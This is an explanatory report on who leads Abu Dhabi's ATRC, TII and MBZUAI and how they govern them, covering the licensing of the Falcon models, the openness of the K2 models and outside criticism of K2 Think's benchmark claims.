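# Who leads Abu Dhabi's AI research bodies (ATRC, TII and MBZUAI), and what they say about open models and AI safety

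## What are ATRC, TII and MBZUAI, and who has led them?

The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) are three state-funded research bodies in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). ATRC is a council of the Abu Dhabi government that directs and funds research in advanced technology. TII is ATRC's applied research laboratory and develops the Falcon family of language models. MBZUAI is a university separate from ATRC, with its own founding law and trustees, and its researchers build the K2 models.

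A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and produce code. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer withholds other materials or the licence restricts use. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training records. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Releasing weights matters for safety because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Anyone in government who wants to stop a release must therefore act beforehand, so it matters who has that power.

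### ATRC and its laboratory

Law No. 14 of 2020, which Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then the ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued on 20 May 2020, created ATRC. The text, in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020), repealed a 2019 law that had set up an Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority. It gave the new council a very wide remit. Its definition of advanced technology includes AI, robotics, aerospace, food, pharmaceuticals, construction and renewable energy, and covers purely academic research as well as commercial work.

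ATRC proposes the emirate's research policy, sets priorities, runs programmes, awards grants to universities and individuals, and may found companies and laboratories. Under the law, it receives an annual government appropriation. It can also draw on investment returns, donations approved by the Executive Council (in effect the emirate's cabinet), and outside support for particular projects, which stays outside the approved budget. The law does not specify any amounts.

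The law also doesn't mention TII, which ATRC runs under its general power to set up laboratories and programmes. In May 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) said it had over 1,100 scientists and researchers in ten research centres. One centre covers AI and digital science, and the others work on subjects such as cryptography, quantum technology, directed energy, propulsion and biotechnology. Falcon therefore comes from a general technology laboratory rather than a dedicated AI company. TII draws on ATRC's public money, and its teams also win outside grants. At the time, its directed-energy researchers had just received $1.5 million from a UAE programme for work on making rain.

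ATRC has two further arms, ASPIRE and VentureOne, according to 24.ae's *من أبوظبي إلى وادي السيليكون*, a September 2026 list of prominent Arabs in AI. VentureOne's job is to bring the research to market. ATRC is legally a body of one emirate, but it also has a national role. The UAE chose it to represent the country at the International Science Council when the UAE joined for the first time in July 2026, according to Al-Ittihad's *«أبحاث التكنولوجيا» ممثلاً وطنياً للدولة في مجلس العلوم الدولي* (2026).

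The 2020 law gives ATRC a board of at least five members, who serve renewable three-year terms, and a secretary-general, who runs ATRC from day to day. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints them all, so the board does not choose who manages ATRC. The secretary-general drafts the strategic plans, budget and organisational structure, which the board and then the Executive Council must approve. ATRC must report to the Executive Council every three months on its work, finances and progress.

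Faisal Al Bannai has been secretary-general from the start. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan appointed him by Decision No. 13 of 2020, which the Technology Innovation Institute announced. Sheikh Mohamed was then crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council, and is now ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. A companion resolution in the same gazette made Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairman of the board, with three other officials and the secretary-general as members.

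Sheikh Khaled has since become crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council. In that role he restructured ATRC's board and remained its chairman, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Al Bannai kept his seat, and the new members included Sultan Al Jaber, the minister of industry and advanced technology, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala.

ATRC also has a director-general. The Executive Council appointed Shahab Issa Abu Shahab Al Suwaidi to the post on 9 June 2023, by Resolution No. 66 of that year. The one-sentence resolution, published in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023), assigns no duties. The 2020 law does not provide for a director-general and gives daily management to the secretary-general, who may delegate powers in writing to senior employees. Al Bannai holds several other offices, so the director-general may handle administration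 on his behalf, but neither text settles this.

### MBZUAI and its trustees

MBZUAI's legal basis is Law No. 25 of 2019, which appeared in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2019) at the end of that September. The university launched in October 2019 with Sir Michael Brady, a professor of oncological imaging at Oxford, as interim president. On 29 November 2020, MBZUAI (2020) announced that Eric Xing, a machine learning researcher from Carnegie Mellon University, would succeed him.

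The first students were not due until January 2021, and the university had made 101 offers from 2,223 applicants. At first it taught only master's and doctoral students, in computer vision, natural language processing and machine learning, but it has since added undergraduates. MBZUAI's *Office of the President* calls Xing a "founding president", which is fair if Brady's year as caretaker is not counted.

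A board of trustees oversees MBZUAI. Al Jaber chaired it from 2019 until early 2025. On 2 February 2025, the university announced in *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) that Al Mubarak would be chairman and that most of the other trustees would also be new. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued the resolution under the directives of the president.

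According to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*, the change brought the university closer to the people who manage the emirate's investments, and the new membership supports this. Brady left, as did the computer scientist Anil Jain and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The new trustees included the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department, the secretary-general of the Executive Council and Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chipmaker AMD. Four of the five directors of MGX, a state-backed AI investment fund, were now among the nine trustees. Only two of the nine, Xing and Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were primarily academics.

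The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 has especially close ties to the new board. G42's group chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, are trustees of the university. Al Mubarak is a director of G42, and Sheikh Tahnoun is its chairman. G42 and MBZUAI jointly launched the reasoning system K2 Think in September 2025, so some of the people who oversee the university also run a company with a stake in its models.

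### The succession

| Body | Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATRC | Chairman of the board | Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed | since 2020 |
| ATRC | Secretary-general | Faisal Al Bannai | since 2020 |
| ATRC | Director-general | Shahab Issa Abu Shahab Al Suwaidi | appointed 9 June 2023 |
| TII | Chief executive | Ray O. Johnson | first holder, until 21 May 2024 |
| TII | Chief executive | Najwa Aaraj | since 21 May 2024 |
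| MBZUAI | President | Sir Michael Brady (interim) | October 2019 to November 2020 |
| MBZUAI | President | Eric Xing | announced 29 November 2020 |
| MBZUAI | Chairman of the trustees | Sultan Al Jaber | 2019 to early 2025 |
| MBZUAI | Chairman of the trustees | Khaldoon Al Mubarak | since early 2025 |

Al Bannai was still secretary-general on 10 September 2026, when 24.ae published its list, and an MBZUAI news item dated 29 April 2026 still listed Xing as president. Aaraj's official biography, Technology Innovation Institute's *Dr. Najwa Aaraj*, lists her as chief executive. Al Mubarak's profile, MBZUAI's *H.E. Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*, lists him as chairman of the trustees, and Sheikh Khaled is listed first on the Advanced Technology Research Council's *Executive Board* page. Below the chief executive, the people who have led TII's AI research include Ebtesam Almazrouei and Hakim Hacid.

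### Who can overrule whom

Gulf Today's *UAE President establishes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) reports that on 22 January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed, as ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC). The council also sits near the top of this structure, and it develops and carries out Abu Dhabi's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Sheikh Tahnoun is chairman and Sheikh Khaled is vice-chairman. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law* lists the other initial members as Al Mubarak, Al Bannai, Peng Xiao and the finance chief Jassem Al Zaabi.

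Sheikh Tahnoun's other posts give the council much of its influence. At the time, he was the UAE's national security adviser and chaired the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the sovereign fund ADQ and G42, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council*. The ruler reconstituted AIATC on 12 February 2025, ten days after the change of trustees at MBZUAI, according to the law firm Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* lists Al Mubarak as secretary general of the reconstituted council, with Al Bannai and Al Jaber among the members.

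At TII, Aaraj reports to ATRC and its secretary-general, who answer to ATRC's board and, above it, the Executive Council and the ruler. At MBZUAI, Xing answers to the trustees, whom the chairman of AIATC names under the ruler's directives. Al Bannai is not one of those trustees and Xing is not on ATRC's board, so neither can give the other orders. Unlike Xing, Al Bannai sits on AIATC, which gives him a say in the AI policy that applies to both institutions.

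The Executive Council can add, remove or transfer ATRC's functions, and it can place the whole organisation under a different authority. The 2020 law does not require the Council to approve individual pieces of research before ATRC or TII publishes them. As the law is worded, ATRC could release a model on its own authority if the work fell within approved plans and budgets. A superior who objected would have to intervene through those plans and budgets or by direct instruction, which the law also allows.

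It is hard to tell from the outside how often that happens, partly because the same people often hold both the senior and the subordinate posts. Sheikh Khaled chairs both ATRC's board and the Executive Council, which receives ATRC's quarterly reports. Al Mubarak sits on the Executive Council and ATRC's board, is secretary general of AIATC, and chairs MBZUAI's board of trustees. Below the ruling family, he seems the person best placed to object to a release at either TII or MBZUAI. The only outside check that the law prescribes for ATRC is an external audit of its accounts, and ATRC's own board picks the auditor.

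This should affect how readers interpret the two men's public statements. Al Bannai is a senior official talking about policy he helps make. Xing runs a university and has more of an academic's standing, but a board full of officials and investors can remove him.

### What the leaders did before

Al Bannai came to research policy from business. He has a degree in finance from Boston University and one in shipping, trade and finance from City University in the UK. He founded Axiom Telecom. His official EDGE biography, *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai*, describes the company as the largest distributor of mobile devices in the Middle East, with annual turnover of $2.5 billion.

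He now chairs EDGE, the Abu Dhabi defence group, and was earlier its chief executive and managing director. Its divisions include missiles and weapons, space and cyber technologies, military platforms and homeland security. Because he also manages the council above TII, he has a professional interest both in giving technology away and in keeping some of it private, and he speaks about safety with knowledge of the weapons business. His role at EDGE does not show that Falcon serves military ends.

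In April 2024 Sheikh Mohamed, as president of the UAE, appointed Al Bannai to a federal role as adviser for strategic research and advanced technology affairs, with the rank of minister, according to The National's *UAE President issues federal decree to appoint advanced technology adviser* (2024). Al Bannai was also chairman of the AI company AI71 that year, according to the programme in World Governments Summit's *H.E. Faisal AlBannai*. He is also a trustee of Khalifa University.

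Aaraj, by contrast, trained as a researcher, but in security rather than language models. She earned a doctorate at Princeton University in applied cryptography and the security of embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. She worked in research groups at IBM, Intel and NEC, and at Intel she contributed to an early prototype based on the TPM 2.0 standard for security chips. She then advised communications and technology clients at the consultancy Booz & Company. Just before TII, she was senior vice president for products and cryptography development at DarkMatter, a UAE cybersecurity company.

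Najwa Aaraj was chief researcher of both the cryptography centre and the autonomous robotics centre at TII. *Najwa Aaraj*, a profile from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, dates that work from May 2019, a year before the law that created ATRC. According to TII, when she became chief executive in 2024, Al Bannai called her the leader the institute needed and said he looked forward to working with her as she set its long-term priorities. His comments suggest she has real freedom to choose what the laboratory works on, within the budget ATRC allows.

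TechTarget's *Najwa Aaraj* also lists her as chief executive of QuantumGate, a VentureOne company that sells encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Her official biography lists a seat on the board of Abu Dhabi Ship Building and an adjunct professorship in machine learning at MBZUAI. The professorship is one of the few personal links between TII and the university.

Of the three, only Xing built a career in AI. He studied at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientists Richard Karp and Michael Jordan, and by 2020 was associate head of research in Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. He had also held visiting posts at Stanford University and Facebook. When MBZUAI appointed him, it credited him with more than 370 papers and reports and over 35,000 citations. His research covered statistical methods for machine learning and the large computing systems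 that run them.

Xing had also founded Petuum, an American start-up that built standardised AI development platforms for industry and had raised over $120 million since 2016. He was still its chairman and chief scientist when MBZUAI hired him. Al Jaber, who chaired the university's trustees, praised him in his welcome as both a business leader and an academic. Xing's own statement that day was about training people to take AI from research into industry, and about using technology "as a form of national empowerment".

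## Why did Al Bannai and TII's leaders release the Falcon models openly?

Faisal Al Bannai told TIME that he released the Falcon models free of charge because he thought the boost to the UAE's reputation would justify the state's spending on them, and the record mostly supports this explanation. He and his colleagues at TII have also defended openness on grounds of competition, transparency and fairness. Those arguments fit some releases better than others, because TII has changed its terms several times and withholds much of what went into the models.

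### From Falcon 40B to Falcon 180B

TII announced Falcon 40B in March 2023 and published its 40 billion weights, also called parameters, on 25 May. TII trained it on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 820 billion of them came from RefinedWeb, a filtered selection of public web pages, according to *Falcon Ascends*, a 2023 article in the newsletter The Batch. The rest came from books, code, academic papers and online conversations. Training took two months on 384 chips, according to Microsoft's *tiiuae-falcon-40b*.

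Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) reported that ATRC described the release as open source for research and commercial use. Yet the first licence required businesses to ask permission and, above a threshold, to pay royalties. Within a week, on 31 May, TII dropped both conditions by moving the model to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributed the change to global demand for "inclusive access to AI". The change came so quickly that TII may well have released the model before deciding whether to give it away.

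Falcon 180B followed in September 2023. It had four and a half times as many parameters as Falcon 40B, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, according to TII's information page, *Falcon-180B*. Perrigo's March 2024 story in TIME about the release decision seems to be about this model. He described a team of 25 computer scientists, training on 4,000 chips, a cost of several million dollars and a release in September. TII had used fewer than a tenth as many chips to train Falcon 40B.

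Al Bannai decided to put the finished model online for free despite what ATRC had spent on it. He reasoned that if the model was as good as the team believed, the gain in reputation would be all the return the government needed. He also expected the release to attract talent, according to TIME's 2024 profile of him.

As planned, the release raised the UAE's profile in AI, and for only a few million dollars. Falcon 180B reached the top of a ranking of open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) compared it with the best-known closed models and put it level with Google's PaLM 2 and behind only OpenAI's GPT-4. Al Bannai told Perrigo that before Falcon "we were not on the map". Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, agreed that the UAE had not been well known for training models until then.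 The evidence that the release attracted talent is thinner, since TIME's profile makes the claim but gives no numbers.

### What each licence allows

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the usual definition of "open source". The definition forbids limits on who may use the software or for what purpose. Only one of the four sets of terms below meets it.

| Terms | What a user may do | What TII forbids or requires | Charge | Open source? |
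|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B, first licence (May 2023) | Use, change and share the model non-commercially | TII's written permission for commercial use | 10% by default of attributable yearly revenue above $1 million | No |
| Falcon 40B, Apache 2.0 (from 31 May 2023) | Use, change, share and sell it for any purpose | Keep the licence and notices with copies | None | Yes, for the weights |
| Falcon 180B licence (September 2023) | Use it commercially on owned or rented servers | Obey the acceptable use policy; get a separate licence to offer shared hosting | None, except by agreement for shared hosting | No |
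| TII Falcon License (December 2024) | Use it commercially, including as a hosted service | Obey the acceptable use policy and bind later users to it | None | No |

TII (2023) warned in the introductory note to the first licence that its terms differed from other "open source" licences. A company that earned $3 million in a year from a Falcon product would have owed 10% of the amount above the $1 million threshold, or $200,000. The terms also covered any model trained on Falcon's outputs.

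The Falcon 180B licence dropped the general royalty but added a restriction on hosting. Without a separate agreement, TII (2023) did not allow anyone to offer outside users "shared instances or managed services" based on the model through an API, which lets one program call another. A bank could run Falcon 180B for itself or build it into a product. A cloud company could rent the bank a machine for its own copy, according to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but could not sell many customers access to one shared copy.

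Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank, thought the clause was meant to control cloud providers. TII had trained the model on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was already offering it to customers, so he suggested that the clause protected that relationship. He acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership, so this is a plausible guess. The clause did harm access, because few people own machines that can run a model of 180 billion parameters, and a shared service is the obvious way for everyone else to use one.

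TII dropped the hosting clause from its licence for the next model, Falcon 2, in May 2024, and left it out of the general licence of December 2024, which it applies to newer models (TII, 2024). TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) still bans illegal uses, uses that exploit or harm minors or other living beings, and verifiable falsehoods meant to hurt people. It also forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which is broad enough to cover harsh satire. TII can change the policy at any time, and users must follow the latest version, so a company that builds on Falcon cannot be sure what rules it will face later.

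Tarkowski was less critical of the limits on use than of the hosting clause, because some supporters of open source see such limits as a sensible way to manage risk. Either restriction alone puts a licence outside the open-source definition.

The licences also distinguish "Source" form, which includes training datasets and code, from "Object" form, which includes the trained model, and state that TII initially provides its models in object form only. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in an academic index of openness, reports that the weights of the 34-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1, a 2025 model, were available, but that reviewers found no training code and only a small sample of the main web dataset. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term for the downloadable Falcon models as a group. MBZUAI has gone further with K2 Horizon, the subject of Combs's September 2026 article, *UAE's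 AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*.

### The leaders' reasons

Al Bannai also gave reasons for openness besides reputation. When Falcon 40B came out, he told Reuters that ATRC wanted "to contribute to the community" and speed up the use of AI. In 2024 he told TIME that countries needed a compelling open-source alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players". A government that relies on a closed American model depends on a foreign company's prices and permission, but nobody can remotely switch off an open model that the government runs on its own servers.

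Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had signed deals with the UAE to use its models by the time of that profile. Such deals also bring the UAE influence, so this argument is hard to separate from the one about national standing. There was also a business interest, because the free models were good advertising for AI71, the company that Al Bannai chaired in 2024, which built its services on Falcon. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement announced a pilot of AI71's models in TAMM, the emirate's public services platform.

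Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed TII's AI Cross-Center Unit in 2023, emphasised transparency more. In an interview with Warner, in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, she argued that publishing the weights promotes transparency and accountability and helps further research. Outsiders who have the weights can test a model for bias, study its internal workings and modify it without asking TII. But they cannot tell from the weights alone which texts TII trained it on or how it filtered them, so they can hold TII to account for the model's behaviour more easily than for its training.

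Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, makes the most idealistic case. He argued in Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI* that everyone should have access to AI as a right, and that it should not be "a privilege of only a few". In the same interview he acknowledged a competitive motive, calling open source a "strategic differentiator" for TII. He also said TII could change the terms or add controls if safety concerns arose. TII's original demand for royalties fits poorly with his argument that access is a right, though TII had dropped the demand about two years before he made it.

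Hacid told Combs at a TII conference in November 2024 that AI should not be in the hands of a few people (*In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case*). He added that users of open systems have access to the whole system and know where their data goes. His point about data is sound, because someone who runs Falcon on their own computer need not send anything to TII. Al Bannai had made the same point to Reuters in 2023 when asked about privacy. Hacid's claim about access to the whole system is too strong, because Falcon's training code and most of its data remain unpublished.

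Hacid is more convincing about computing power. "Not everyone has access to high-end GPUs," the chips that run large models, he said in Capacity's *Inside Falcon*. TII responded in December 2024 with Falcon 3, a set of models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. Some of them can run offline on a laptop, which makes them much more accessible in practice than Falcon 180B.

As chief executive, Aaraj has said less about openness than about usefulness and national capability. When TII launched Falcon-H1 in May 2025, she said it was for "settings where resources are limited but ambitions are high", according to Aletihad. That supports Hacid's point about cheap, practical models. In Inc. Arabia's *Rooted In Resolve* (2025), she said one of TII's main mandates was to build "sovereign technologies", meaning those under the UAE's own control, and help the country export them. She wanted more exports, more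 start-ups and higher start-up valuations, but made no argument of her own for giving models away.

Aaraj also recalled that she and Al Bannai had discussed such a research organisation years earlier, when she worked at DarkMatter, which he had founded. By her account, they wanted it to produce sovereign, strategic technology with commercial potential. Open release therefore looks like a method TII chose for one product and could change for the next.

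### The data that Al Bannai would keep private

Al Bannai has been open about the limits of this sharing. He told TIME that anyone can scrape public sources and that "the real jewel is in the private data", meaning records held by hospitals and state-backed industries. The UAE is willing to use these records to train future proprietary models for governments and companies. Competitors cannot get Abu Dhabi's hospital records, but they can collect the same web pages as TII, so TII loses little by sharing a model trained on those pages.

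Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, criticised this advantage in Project Syndicate in September 2024. She argued that authoritarian government helps AI companies in the UAE and China by giving them easier access to large amounts of personal data. She said both countries have privacy laws but enforce them loosely when they get in the way of AI development. She wrote that UAE firms had been allowed to train models on anonymised healthcare data and data from state-backed industries, while Western firms would face many legal hurdles to doing the same. She concluded that a democracy could not copy the UAE's approach.

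Zhang's criticism applies better to the proprietary models that Al Bannai described than to Falcon, whose success she opened with. Falcon 40B learned mostly from the public web, and she offered no evidence that TII had trained any Falcon model on patient records. The research she cited on government data and company performance was about China. Still, Al Bannai's remarks support her main point, since he presented the state's willingness to use such data as a national advantage. Neither ATRC nor TII appears to have answered her publicly. Al Bannai's 2023 reply about privacy doesn't address her worry about the people whose records go into training, because it concerned the data of people who use Falcon.

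### Falcon since 2024

The Falcon Foundation, a non-profit launched in 2024 with a pledge of $300 million, was meant to make the open-source policy last. The pledge was many times what Falcon 180B had cost to train. The foundation is supposed to promote open-source generative AI, adapt Falcon to particular industries and provide computing resources for research, according to Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*. Al Bannai said such initiatives steer AI towards "greater transparency and accessibility". The article mentions no grants or spending figures, so the pledge is better evidence of intention than of results.

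TII's models have become smaller. The National (2025) covered the launch of Falcon-H1, whose largest model has 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Falcon 180B. TII said this model outperformed others of similar size from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. Al Bannai said at the time that leadership in AI was "not about scale for the sake of scale". In early 2026 TII released Falcon H1R 7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on Hugging Face for public use, according to TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI*.

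TII has been slower to share some of its Arabic models. Anyone could download Falcon-H1 in May 2025, but Falcon Arabic, announced at the same time, was "not currently available for download", according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*.

In October 2026 TII announced three more specialised models, according to a report by the state news agency WAM carried by Al Bayan (2026). Falcon Emirati has 7 billion parameters and handles the Emirati dialect. Falcon ASR has 1.6 billion parameters and turns speech into text, and Falcon OCR Arabic reads text from images and documents. Falcon Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of Emirati expressions, heritage and poetry, and beat every open Arabic or multilingual model in the comparison. WAM reported that people would be able to use Falcon Emirati through TII's Falcon Chat service, but did not mention whether its weights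 could be downloaded.

The leaders' comments that day were mainly about control. Al Bannai said that having these capabilities in the UAE gave the country real freedom to develop them and set its own priorities, and Aaraj spoke of building sovereign AI. Hacid returned to openness a month later, saying in remarks to WAM that Al Bayan published that sharing models, tests and research builds trust, attracts talent and lets others build on the results. Al Bannai had made a similar case for releasing Falcon in 2023.

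Falcon no longer competes for the top place among open models overall. The leading open-weight models now come mostly from China and are far larger. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion, although each model uses only a small share of its parameters to produce any one token. TII can still lead in Emirati Arabic or among models small enough for a laptop. Both are useful, but they support a more modest claim to national standing than the one Al Bannai could make in September 2023.

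In 2024 he told TIME that he was working on a larger multimodal model, one that handles images or sound as well as text, to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o. TII does not appear to have released it. Every major Falcon language model since then has been much smaller than Falcon 180B, and the speech and document models of October 2026 are each built for a narrow task.

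## How has Eric Xing argued for open AI research at MBZUAI?

Eric Xing argues that open research gives more people access to advanced AI, lets outsiders check how developers built a model, and wins the UAE influence abroad. MBZUAI has gone further than TII by publishing the training data and code behind most of its K2 models as well as the weights. But it has sometimes announced too much too early. Outsiders found serious problems with the test scores of one K2 model and that the promised data for another was missing at launch.

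### Xing's reasons

Xing's first arguments for open research were scientific. In *LLM360*, a paper he co-wrote, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) complained that most developers of "open" models released the final weights and little else. They argued that without the training data, it is hard to trace a model's biases or tell whether it was trained on the questions used to test it, and that without the code, others struggle to repeat the work. For example, Meta had disclosed the mix of data behind its LLaMA model but not the code that processed it, and models trained on an outside reconstruction of that data scored lower than LLaMA.

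They also wanted developers to publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Without them, a researcher who wants to know when a model acquires some ability may have to train a new model from scratch. The paper compared 14 earlier models, including Falcon, and found that developers were disclosing less over time.

Xing made a more political case in a Fortune interview published in July 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*). He wanted to widen access to advanced tools, especially for countries and researchers outside the US and China. He said that "open source applies pressure on closed systems" and that without it fewer people could build with these technologies or even understand them.

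Few people outside large institutions can do much with the files for MBZUAI's 65-billion-parameter model, even though they are free. Each checkpoint takes up more than 100 gigabytes, and the university's own team had uploaded only a third of those from the main stage of training because it lacked storage. So the university's smaller models probably do more to widen access.

Openness is also a strategic choice for the UAE. Xing described the country to Goldman as a "strong island" of American alignment in the Middle East, and his university as an "ambassador center" for open source, intellectual freedom and scientific transparency. Al Bannai hoped Falcon would raise the UAE's profile, while Xing directs his argument more at Washington. He said that if the US wants influence in AI, it needs institutions like his, or "other countries will step in and define the direction."

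In the same interview, Xing said "there is no AI war" between the US and China. He thought the US was "way ahead in ideas, in people, and in the innovation environment", and that censorship, limited hardware and a weaker culture of bottom-up innovation held China back. He added that many top engineers in the US may be of Chinese origin, but that they became top engineers only after studying and working in the US.

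These are reasons to think the US is winning the contest, but they don't show that there is no contest. His warning about other countries stepping in also implies a contest, at least for influence. His low opinion of Chinese AI has become harder to defend for open models, because Chinese developers now make most of the leading ones. Seven weeks after the interview appeared, his own university launched a system built on a Chinese model.

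Xing's team has only briefly addressed the objection that anyone can misuse an open model. In *LLM360 K2*, another paper Xing co-wrote, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued that their model added no new risk because better open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3, were already available. That argument was reasonable for a model that trailed the leaders, but it gets weaker as MBZUAI's models catch up.

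### From LLM360 to K2 Think

LLM360 began as a joint project of MBZUAI and Petuum, the company Xing had founded, with researchers from several American universities. Its first two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, had 6.7 billion parameters each. The team released the weights, data, code and training records of both, with 360 checkpoints for Amber and 143 for CrystalCoder. More than half of Amber's training text came from RefinedWeb, the web dataset that TII had made for Falcon, so TII's partial openness had already helped MBZUAI.

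K2-65B followed in 2024. The team trained it from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens and reported that it matched Meta's Llama 2 70B with about 35% less computation. The team also published the exact order in which the model saw its training data, 140 checkpoints, and a record of what went wrong, including two sudden jumps in the model's error rate. *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think*, a later press release carried by AAP, called K2-65B the world's first fully reproducible open-source foundation model. That claim is too strong, because Amber was already fully open and the LLM360 paper had credited an earlier project, Pythia, with the same aim. Liu, Tan and colleagues claimed only to be the first at that size.

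In May 2025 the university founded the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which has sites in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick. IFM now builds the K2 models.

MBZUAI released its reasoning system K2 Think with G42 on 9 September 2025. MBZUAI (2025) said that the system, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times larger. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) also claimed "frontier performance" in the technical report, *K2-Think*. However, according to The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025), the university did not claim that K2 Think matched the strongest systems overall.

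Unlike the earlier models, K2 Think was built on another company's model. Dataconomy's *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5* (2025) reported that IFM started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and trained it further. IFM published the weights, its own training data and its code, but it could not publish Qwen's training data, which Alibaba had not released. By the standard that Xing and his co-authors set in 2023, K2 Think was only partly open.

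### The ETH Zurich critique

Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab soon challenged K2 Think's performance claims in a September 2025 post called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. Their most serious objection was contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. A model that has seen a question before may remember the answer instead of working it out. They found that K2 Think's training data included 87 of the 173 problems in one mathematics test, Omni-MATH-Hard, and about 22% of the problems in the model's main coding test.

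The contaminated test, Omni-MATH-Hard, also made up about 66% of the combined score, because K2 Think's developers weighted the four mathematics tests by their number of problems.

The ETH researchers also thought the comparison with other models was unfair. For K2 Think's published scores, a second model drafted a plan, and the system then produced three answers and picked the best. The rival models were tested without these steps. The developers had also run OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models at medium reasoning effort, although a higher setting was available. In their own tests, the ETH researchers found K2 Think competent but well below the larger models it had supposedly matched.

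IFM's director, Hector Liu, had told reporters at the launch that the project was "more like a system than just a model", according to Dataconomy. That partly answers the second criticism, since a user of the system does benefit from the planner and the extra attempts, but a fair test would still have given the rivals similar help. It doesn't answer the criticism about contamination. The overlap doesn't show how many points K2 Think gained from it, but it makes Omni-MATH-Hard poor evidence that the system can solve new problems.

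The critique also supports Xing's case for openness. The ETH researchers could search K2 Think's training data for leaked test questions because the data was public. The LLM360 paper had argued for publishing training data because leaked questions are much easier to study when outsiders can look for them. Nobody outside Alibaba could run the same search on the data behind Qwen 2.5.

MBZUAI does not appear to have replied to the ETH researchers directly, but IFM's later work deals with the problem. The technical report on its next base model, *K2-V2* (December 2025), included a test of memorisation. The team gave several models the opening sentences of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and counted how often each model completed the next sentence word for word. On the 2025 questions, K2-V2 did so for 14.4% of sentences, compared with 23.4% for a Qwen 2.5 model of similar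 size and 9.9% for Llama 3.1. This suggests that K2-V2 relied less on memory than Qwen did, but the developer ran the test itself.

MBZUAI announced the second version of K2 Think in *K2 Think V2* (2026), which described the new training data as "fully decontaminated from downstream evaluations" but did not mention the ETH critique. The announcement included results from an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, which found that the further training had cut the model's hallucination rate from 89% to 52% on one test. That is a large improvement on a poor starting point, and MBZUAI deserves credit for publishing both figures.

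### What "sovereign" means

MBZUAI called K2 Think V2, released on 27 January 2026, "fully sovereign". It meant that IFM had controlled every stage, from choosing the first training data to the final tuning, and no longer depended on anyone else's base model. The 70-billion-parameter system builds on K2-V2, which IFM had trained from scratch and released with its complete training data. MBZUAI (2026) linked this to "national AI sovereignty" and said that V2 was the first version to be open "from end-to-end", in effect admitting that the first K2 Think was not.

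Anyone may download K2-V2 and gain much the same independence, so a sovereign model in this sense need not be private. It can also rely on training data from foreign models. IFM used a model from the French company Mistral to write about 950 billion words of questions and answers for V2's training. It had Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS write out solutions to mathematics problems, and added an Nvidia dataset that contained solutions by China's DeepSeek-R1. The team had to filter out phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT", which GPT-OSS occasionally wrote in its reasoning.

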